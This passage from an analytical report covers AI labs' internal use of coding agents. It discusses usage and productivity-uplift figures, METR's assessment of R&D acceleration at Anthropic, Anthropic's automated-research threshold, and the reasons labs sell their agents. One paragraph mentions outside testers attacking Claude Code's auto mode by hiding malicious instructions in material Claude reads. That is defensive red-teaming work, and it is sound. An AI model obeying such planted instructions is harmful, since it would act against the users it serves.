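Lab staff also run many agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at the same time, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June the top 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day, equivalent to two and a half agents working around the clock.

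This is possible partly because each agent has its own copy of the code, so agents do not overwrite one another's work. It also helps that OpenAI's employees have no limit on the tokens they use, according to Every. An engineer with a list of bugs can give each one to a separate agent without thinking about the cost. Anthropic, by contrast, lets Claude Tag's customers set spending limits for the whole company and for individual channels.

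Staff and customers use much the same harness, but staff get new versions first. The Claude Code team first releases a feature to Anthropic's employees and some early customers, and sells it more widely only if enough employees keep using it.

The team also changes the harness to suit each new model. For Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, it cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, while older models kept the long version. Earlier models needed examples, but the new ones produced better ideas without them. The team softened some rules too, such as an instruction to always check changes to the user interface, which made sense for a new page but wasted time when the user only wanted to correct a word.

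In a talk summarised by ZenML, a machine learning software company, Boris Cherny explained why the harness stays thin. Extra software around a model can improve its performance in a particular area by 10–20%, but the next model often makes the gain disappear. According to the summary, the team rewrote Claude Code every few months, and none of the code in use was more than six months old.

This is largely compatible with Lopopolo's advice to invest heavily in the agent's surroundings, because the two teams are mostly talking about different things. A harness that makes up for a model's poor judgement loses its value when the judgement improves. But even a much better model still has to find out what a company's code is supposed to do, and needs tests and logs to see whether a change worked.

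### What a customer could rebuild

Customers can buy or copy most of the steps between requesting a change and merging it. OpenAI gives them the same two controls over Codex that it uses itself: a sandbox and a policy on when the agent must ask for permission. Customers can also buy Claude Tag and Code Review. They can set their own rules about who approves changes, and can follow Lopopolo's design for documentation without paying OpenAI.

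| Part of the set-up | What a customer can get | What still depends on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in chat | Claude Tag, connected to the customer's own channels | The lab's own conversations |
| Sandbox and approvals | The same kinds of control | Permission to act on the lab's systems |
| Automated review | Code Review, or a reviewer of its own | Tests based on the lab's past incidents |
| Documentation for agents | The same design, applied to its own code | The content of the lab's documents |
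| Many agents at once | As many as it can pay for | Use without token limits |
| Harness | Much the same one, usually a little later | Early versions, and features that staff rejected |
| Watching training runs | The same method on its own cluster | The lab's cluster, training code and data |

Money is probably not the main obstacle for the review step. Lopopolo's team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. At Anthropic's usual price of $15 to $25 per review, reviewing each one once would cost $22,500 to $37,500, far less than the salary of one engineer in San Francisco. But running agents without limits can be expensive, as the daily spending of OpenAI's researchers shows.

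The preparation may be harder to copy. Lopopolo's team began with an empty repository, so it could design everything for agents from the start. Lopopolo warns other companies not to expect the same results without a similar investment. Most companies have years of old code, with explanations that are missing or wrong. They would have to write the documentation and tests first, although agents can help with that.

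The last row of the table hardly matters to a company that does not train large models. Such a company can use an agent to find faults in its own systems, much as Anthropic did with the crashed jobs. A rival AI lab with its own cluster and training code could rebuild almost the entire set-up around a model it buys. The release gap would still hold it back, because many OpenAI employees can start adapting their instructions and tools to a new model before the rival has access.

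## How much do the agents speed up a lab's own work?

A lab that keeps an agent from its rivals can gain no more from this than the agent adds to the lab's own work. Published figures for what the agents add run from less than 2 times to 52 times. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things:

- **Usage** is how long the agents run and how much computing they use.
- **Output** is what they help to produce, such as code and experiments.
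- **Researcher uplift** is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it.
- **AI R&D acceleration** is how many times faster a lab's models improve than in an earlier reference period.

The speedup in a lab's work matters more than the agents' usage or output, because it shows whether the next model is arriving sooner. Usage and output are much easier to count, but agents can write a lot of code that improves no model, and a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for processors.

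### How much the agents run

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which Jungco converts into 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the people had worked. The August figure includes agents that other agents started, so one instruction from a researcher can add several agents' hours to the total. It also counts time spent on failed tasks the same as time spent on successful ones.

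OpenAI's spending figures have the same weakness, but they show that use is very uneven. The 90th-percentile researcher uses more than $7,000 of inference a day at customer prices, roughly 12 times as much as the median researcher, so the agents have probably changed some researchers' work far more than others'. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects.

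OpenAI had an agent review its researchers' sessions with agents and judge which had succeeded. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to step in at least once, so the agents still take up some of the researchers' time.

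Anthropic has a similar measure, for which Claude judges the sessions. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies used AI to grade AI work, and neither figure measures how much time a successful session saved.

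### Code, experiments and decisions

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. But an engineer who now reviews code instead of writing it may or may not be faster.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic compares the present with 2021–2025 instead, which makes some difference because code per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb.

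OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began tracking the number in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

Anthropic's most dramatic number comes from a test it runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and tries to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still give correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

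The test measures the speed of one small program, and somebody has already set the goal and the scoring, so a 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that research goes 52 times faster. A lab's main training code also has much less waste left in it. When Google's AlphaEvolve improved an important operation in Gemini's training, total training time fell by 1%.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement too. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It then showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

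Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done poorly, so a model could win most of these comparisons and still make worse decisions than the researchers in general. The improvement between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same 129 moments.

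The agents' share of whole research projects has also grown. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026. By August it did about a quarter, with people still supervising.

### Why 8 times the code is not 8 times the research

Suppose a research project takes ten days. The researcher spends five of them writing code and five on everything else, such as choosing the question and making sense of the results. An agent now makes the coding 8 times faster, so it takes five-eighths of a day. The rest still takes five days. The project now takes 5.625 days instead of ten, which makes the whole only 1.78 times faster:

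1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78

Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five days because the agent does not speed up the rest of the work, so the researcher would be only twice as fast.

This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of project in the same way. If they did, they would finish 1.78 times as many projects and write 1.78 times as much code. Anthropic's staff are writing 8 times as much code, so they must have changed how they work, perhaps by testing several ideas where they once tested one.

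Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked out what the eightfold figure implies if researchers divide their time sensibly. The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked. If the amount of code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. In this model, extra code still raises output, but each addition raises it by less than the one before.

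The uplift comes out close to 2.8 whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time towards other work. They could then have produced 8 times the code only if the agents had made coding much faster, by about 23 times in one of Kwa's cases, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their day on it, and a speedup of about 5 times is enough to explain the same amount of code.

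It depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| All code is alike, and AI speeds up only coding | 2.83 |
| The same, with code a poorer or better substitute for other work | 2.75–2.91 |
| AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84–2.08 |
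| All code is alike, and AI also makes the other work 1.3 times faster | 3.22 |

The 1.83 in the table is uncertain. It comes from ten developers in an early-2025 trial, and the plausible range is 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Wordiness could account for that later rise only if the newer models were much wordier than the older ones, and Kwa's impression is that they are not.

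It is harder to rule out that some of the extra code hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. People might also write more code simply because it has become more fun. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 times in the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree, but the calculation at least shows that "8 times the code" is best read as around 2 or 3 times the research per person.

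### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys are another way to measure uplift. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explained what a literal fourfold uplift would mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times faster, including thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely at the time. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt has since admitted being seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

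People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown no longer applies, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

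Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the result is unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once.

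The best way to measure uplift has therefore become very difficult just as the uplift has become large. METR (2026) resorted to its own survey, which asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can easily differ because someone may, for example, make a chart in a third of the time but find that it wasn't worth making.

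METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that this risk was low. METR objected that the sample was small and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

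In October 2026, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But the number came from informal Slack polls. METR considered it very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

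### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

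METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw the company's internal data on training compute, headcount, spending on agents, the efficiency of its algorithms, and the benchmark scores of its models, including three it had not released. thezvi quotes the full list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and before publication it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

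The main public result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into a single number. METR compared Anthropic's progress on this index before and after October 2025 and found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

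Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic may simply have been catching up with its competitors, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. Rodriguez mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

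The philosopher Toby Ord has made a more specific objection, which Rodriguez also describes. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This matters because the jump won't recur every year the way a faster trend may.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That is fair, but it means outsiders have to take METR's word. The scores of the unreleased models also help answer Ord. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in an earlier model's documentation, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. If Mythos had been a single jump followed by progress at the old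 rate, adding later models should have lowered the estimate.

A benchmark index can also overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them. Progress on messier work may be slower. But METR points out that improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even while AI has been solving famous open problems.

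### How much of it is due to AI?

A lab can speed up for reasons unrelated to its agents, most obviously more computing power. METR is confident that computing power does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The company's training compute has been growing since before October 2025, and METR found that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says these other causes cannot explain why it has lasted so long, and METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of it. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

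Some public evidence supports the view that agents speed up a lab's own work. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also told METR how the agents had changed their work, and one described finding promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The agents mostly helped people do research, and METR saw only early signs of fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

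If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, then AI adds roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without it, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate, so the agents multiply its speed by about 1.6. The true figure may be a little higher, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period. It is still far below the 8, 12 and 52 in other measurements, and this figure, rather than those, limits what Anthropic could gain by keeping its agents from a rival.

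The limit may rise. METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas or computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of a significant one. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, which tracks how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on other labs to publish the same measure and proposed using it to pace AI development. This measure shows how fast a lab is progressing, but working out how much of that progress comes from agents would take the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

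### The uplift behind a doubling

If AI doubles the rate at which models improve, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more by working backwards from a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into its training and on how efficiently the training uses it. Researchers mostly improve efficiency. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

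Better methods come from both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power that agents can't supply. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in discoveries, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher speed, the labour speedup may need to be about 10 times just to maintain that pace.

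Kwa arrives at a much lower requirement, about 3.5 times, using a formula from Greenblatt:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, labour has to become 3.52 times as productive to double the speed of research. The main difference is that Kwa considers a doubling of research speed, while Cotra considers a doubling of model improvement, part of which comes from training compute that the agents don't increase. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

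Cotra's estimate of the necessary uplift, 10, is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack, a match Cotra finds surprisingly good. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the necessary uplift could be substantially more or less than 10, as Cotra stresses, and the Slack polls are poor evidence for any number.

Kwa's figures fit what Anthropic reported in April 2026. An uplift of 2.5 times would make research about 1.7 times faster under Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic wrote that the acceleration due to AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and that most of it was in engineering rather than in research judgement.

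### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Whether AI has doubled the rate of progress has practical consequences at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic plans to strengthen security and monitor its own AI development more closely when it reaches that threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and nobody in the dispute argues that such a model exists. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years of baseline progress in one year. The baseline is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and Anthropic also compares its progress with the fastest sustained pace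 it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not met this threshold and put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

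METR read both Anthropic's public report and a private version with more data. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

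METR objected that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. "Less than a factor of 2" is literally correct for 1.97, but few readers would guess that the number was so close to 2.

Cotra went further than METR, concluding on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra argued that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main cause, while the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a more cautious statement made on 5 November by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to tell exactly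 how much.

The measurements aren't precise enough to show whether the factor is just under or just over 2. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and changing the benchmarks or baseline moves the estimate by more than the difference in dispute. Cotra's reading of the policy seems better for October, since a doubling was by then the best single estimate. For July, the evidence for and against her reading is about evenly balanced.

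On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met it. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

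Expectations are worth counting because, as METR (2026) points out, a trend in capabilities is visible only after a lab has built the models that show it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed, and the 10 November filing also said further reports would follow.

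## Why do labs sell the agents they use themselves?

Labs sell their agents mainly because they need money for computing power, and because customers find things that a lab's own staff miss. Holding an agent back also does little harm to rivals that can buy a similar one elsewhere. The best-documented example is Anthropic's decision to release Claude Code, which the company had considered keeping to itself.

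### How Anthropic came to release Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, on a small team that tried out product ideas. He told Platformer, in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to build products at all. He said any product would have to involve coding, because that would help the company build better coding models and study safety.

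Cherny built the prototype in a couple of days to learn how developers' programs send requests to Claude. It ran in a terminal, so he didn't have to design an interface. When he asked what music he was listening to, Claude, to his surprise, wrote a short program that checked his music player. He posted about it in Slack and got two reactions.

Cherny also gave the tool to his teammates, and the next day he found one of them writing code with it. Most early users gave it small jobs, such as running Git commands or writing simple tests. According to Platformer, 20% of Anthropic's engineers started using it on the day he released it inside the company.

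Cherny described Anthropic's launch review, held in November or December 2024, on a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator, which the site Versolexis has transcribed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw how steeply the number of daily users was rising and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. He wasn't, as the engineers had been telling one another about it.

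Amodei remembers events a little differently. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that around the beginning of 2025 he decided that models could noticeably speed up a lab's own research, and encouraged staff to experiment with them. The tool, then called Claude CLI, caught on so fast that he thought Anthropic should probably launch it.

If Cherny has the dates right, the tool was popular before Amodei began encouraging people to use it. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) also describes Amodei as surprised by the enthusiasm, though it relies at least partly on Cherny. Both men agree that heavy use by staff led to the release.

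Foxxe Labs' *The Accidental Revolution* quotes Cherny as saying that the team wasn't sure it wanted to launch the tool publicly: "We thought it could be our secret sauce." Selling it would share that advantage with competitors. In this account, Anthropic decided to launch because it learns about safety and its models' abilities by giving tools to real users.

Foxxe Labs is a secondary source, but Cherny has also given the safety reason in interviews. Amodei gave Patel a more commercial explanation. Anthropic had many hundreds of employees who were at least somewhat like its customers, so their enthusiasm suggested the product would sell. Amodei did not mention losing a competitive advantage.

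Anthropic had less to protect than "secret sauce" implies. Cherny had built the prototype on the same paid service that outside developers used, so competitors could already buy the model, and only a thin harness was private.

Claude Code was also not very good yet when Anthropic released it in February 2025, as one item in the announcement of a new model. It was writing only 10–20% of Cherny's code at the time, and did not write all of it until November. It also took many months to become popular with customers. Exclusive use of the tool was therefore worth little when Anthropic gave it up. Anthropic never had to decide whether to start selling a tool that already wrote most of the company's code, although it faces a similar decision with every new model.

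### Money for computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic were both spending far more than they earned in June 2026, according to Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*. Coding tools were a promising source of revenue, because companies already spend heavily on software and will pay to make their engineers faster.

In a February 2026 podcast interview with Cherny, Lenny Rachitsky put Claude Code's revenue at $2 billion and Anthropic's at $15 billion, according to a transcript on Versolexis. By those figures, Claude Code brought in about 13% of the total, but coding earned Anthropic more than that because makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor, also pay for Claude. The amounts are probably well out of date, since *Head of Claude Code*, in Lenny's Newsletter, reported that daily users had doubled in the previous month.

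Amodei used made-up numbers to explain to Patel why a lab needs this money. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half for research and training and half to run models for customers. If customers pay three times what it costs to serve them, the lab takes in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. It would still break even if customers used only a third of the computing power.

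A lab that used all of its computing power for research would earn nothing. It could not raise money or sign deals for more computing power, so it would have much less to work with the following year. The extra research would also bring diminishing returns, because each improvement in a model takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. In Amodei's example, raising the research share from 50% to 70% gives researchers 1.4 times as much computing power but produces only a slightly better model.

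Selling agents can leave a lab's researchers with less computing power in the short run. A lab has to order computing power long before it knows how many customers it will have. If it gets more customers than it expected, serving them uses processors that would otherwise have run experiments, so the lab makes more money that year but does less research.

Internal use can't replace this income, but a lab could earn it in other ways. It could sell chatbots and keep its agents, or sell work its agents have done, as Physical Superintelligence does. Google can pay for AI research from its advertising income. The revenue argument is therefore strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no older business to support them.

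This argument also supports selling some agent more strongly than it supports selling the newest one. But a lab can't rely on selling old models for long. Patel suggested that a lab that stopped training new models would stay profitable for about two months, until competitors had something better. Amodei agreed that such a lab would fall behind and lose its customers. A lab that trained better models but kept them all inside would lose customers too, because customers can only compare the models on sale.

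### Feedback from staff and from customers

Using an agent in-house before selling it makes it a better product. The people who build it sit near the people who use it, and Cherny sometimes stands behind colleagues to watch them work. In the early days he tried to fix every problem within minutes of hearing about it. People kept reporting problems because they saw that he acted on their reports.

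Some features began as staff habits. Anthropic's engineers were writing files of notes for Claude to read at the start of a task, so the team made this a standard part of the product. Staff also stopped bad ideas early. Cherny once replaced the output of Claude's commands with short summaries, and employees objected within a day because those running jobs on a cluster needed to see the details.

A large staff can also correct the product team's assumptions about what users want. Cat Wu told Willison that she had not understood why anyone would want to control Claude Code on a laptop from a phone, because she ran her own tasks on remote servers. Then she learned that many people plugged in their laptops at night and kept working from the couch. Anthropic's rule of releasing only the features that employees keep using helps it distinguish features like this one from ideas that only their inventor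 likes.

But employees can be wrong about what customers want. In another change, Claude Code stopped listing each file that Claude read and showed only how many it had read. Staff used this version for a month before customers got it. Many customers complained on GitHub that they wanted the details back. Anthropic added a setting to show them, but people still disliked it, and the team had to keep revising it.

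Another difference is that customers pay for the agent, so they have a more direct reason than the lab's staff to care about its cost. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code for free, and some were using more than $1,000 worth of it in a day in 2025, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code*. Customers were paying an average of about $6 per day of use, or roughly $120 over 20 working days, when Cursor cost $20 a month. Wu said then that the team cared about cost "insofar as it's very correlated with latency", meaning that expensive answers are usually slow.

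Cherny advises companies to give engineers as many tokens as possible at first and economise later. This may well be good advice, but his employer, Anthropic, sells tokens. The advice also suits Anthropic's engineers, who don't have to justify the expense, better than it suits a small business.

Customers' code is different too. Cherny's claim that coding is "solved" applies only to the kind of coding he does, mostly on small and fairly new codebases. He told Platformer that coding is not solved for customers such as NASA, whose code is large and complicated, and that Claude still makes mistakes there. If Anthropic had judged its models only on the Claude Code team's work, it would have overestimated them.

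Big customers can show a lab where its models fail. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with the financial technology company Ramp, someone from Ramp describes giving the Fable model some of the worst problems in a very large codebase. One was removing import cycles, where parts of a program depend on each other in a circle. Fable made a lot of progress, and Ramp merged much of its code. Ramp can give the next model the problems Fable did not solve.

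Customers have also found uses that Anthropic had not planned for. One used Claude Code to look after tomato plants, and another used it to recover wedding photos from a damaged hard drive. These customers put up with a terminal that most of them had no other reason to use, so Anthropic took about 10 days to build Cowork, a version for people who don't write code.

Anthropic might have thought of Cowork even without customers. One of its data scientists was using Claude Code for analysis in May 2025, and by early 2026 about half of its sales team used it. But these employees worked at an AI company and had engineers nearby to help, so the customers who used Claude Code for their photos and tomatoes were better evidence that ordinary people wanted an agent.

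Anthropic can now also use agents to read this feedback. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that Claude finds feature ideas in GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack, and that on many mornings he wakes up to changes Claude has come up with, written and tested, with screenshots. If Anthropic had kept Claude Code internal, Claude would have had little feedback to read outside the company's Slack.

Wolff, an Anthropic engineer who has worked on Claude Code, argues in *Engineering at AI Speed* that when code takes almost no effort to write, the only competitive advantage left is how fast a team learns. If he is right, a company that hears from millions of users has an advantage over one that hears only from its staff, provided it can tell which complaints matter.

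Learning from customers is a stronger reason to sell a coding agent than a research agent. Customers write many kinds of software that a lab never would, so the lab can learn a lot about coding from them, but few of them train large AI models. A lab that wants to know whether its agent designs good training experiments can learn more from its own researchers, who do this work regularly and can discuss the results without giving away secrets.

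### Learning about safety

Anthropic released Claude Code early partly to see how its models behave in real use. Cherny told Rachitsky that observing real use is one of three ways the company studies model safety, along with examining what happens inside a model and testing its behaviour in artificial situations. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), he thinks laboratory tests can't fully show how reliable or safe a model is.

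Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for four or five months before its release, because the company was not sure that such an agent was safe. Cherny had started work on it only shortly before those months began, and the team would have needed some of them to finish the product anyway, so Anthropic may not have delayed the release much for safety.

Real use has led to some safety improvements. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that Anthropic added protection to Cowork against accidental file deletion after a user lost files that way. An engineer who keeps backups and reads every warning is less likely to run into this problem, or to report it as serious.

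Staff can find many other problems before customers do. In Claude Code's auto mode, another model approves actions instead of the user, much as in Codex. Anthropic's staff started using it in January 2026, and the public got it on 24 March. Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack it, for example by hiding malicious instructions in material Claude would read. Wu said Anthropic had dealt with every problem the testers found, though she did not claim auto mode catches everything.

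A lab can learn much of what it needs to know by using an agent internally and paying people to attack it, but it would miss some of the careless mistakes, unusual computer setups and determined criminals that come with public use. Whether learning about these is worth the risks of release depends on the agent. An agent that deletes a user's folder does fairly little harm, but a lab can't responsibly release an agent to find out whether it helps people make weapons.

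The safety argument is also convenient for Anthropic, since following it makes money, but that doesn't make it wrong. Cherny described coding as a way to study safety even before Anthropic had chosen a product, but he gave this account in 2026, when Claude Code was already a great commercial success.

### Recruitment and reputation

A good product can attract people to the lab that makes it. Thariq Shihipar told Willison that a friend had urged him to try Claude Code around the time Claude Opus 4 came out. After trying it, he decided he needed to work at Anthropic, and he now works on Claude Code.

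Selling an agent can evidently help a company attract a good engineer, but it may not be enough to keep one. In 2025 Cherny himself left Anthropic for Cursor, partly because he was a fan of its product, and went back after two weeks because he missed Anthropic's focus on safety.

These are only two people, and nobody has measured how much a popular agent helps with hiring once pay and the lab's mission are taken into account. An internal agent could attract some people too. Cherny said some companies had begun to offer unlimited tokens as a perk. But outsiders can't try an internal agent, so they have to rely on what the lab tells them about it.

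There is better evidence that developers' opinions help sales. Engineers tried Claude Code in the evenings or at weekends, took it to work if they liked it, and got their teams to use it. Their companies officially adopted it later. Cherny had expected Anthropic to sell it to the managers of large companies. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, John Collison told Amodei that engineers are used to adopting new tools and like to argue about which is best. A lab could not have gained this following with a tool that only its staff could use.

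### Does selling an agent arm competitors?

Some of the customers are competitors, which is a reason for labs not to sell their agents. Nolan reports that Microsoft's major engineering teams have widely adopted Claude Code, even though the company sells its own coding tool, GitHub Copilot. Anthropic is therefore helping a competitor write software, possibly including software that competes with Claude Code.

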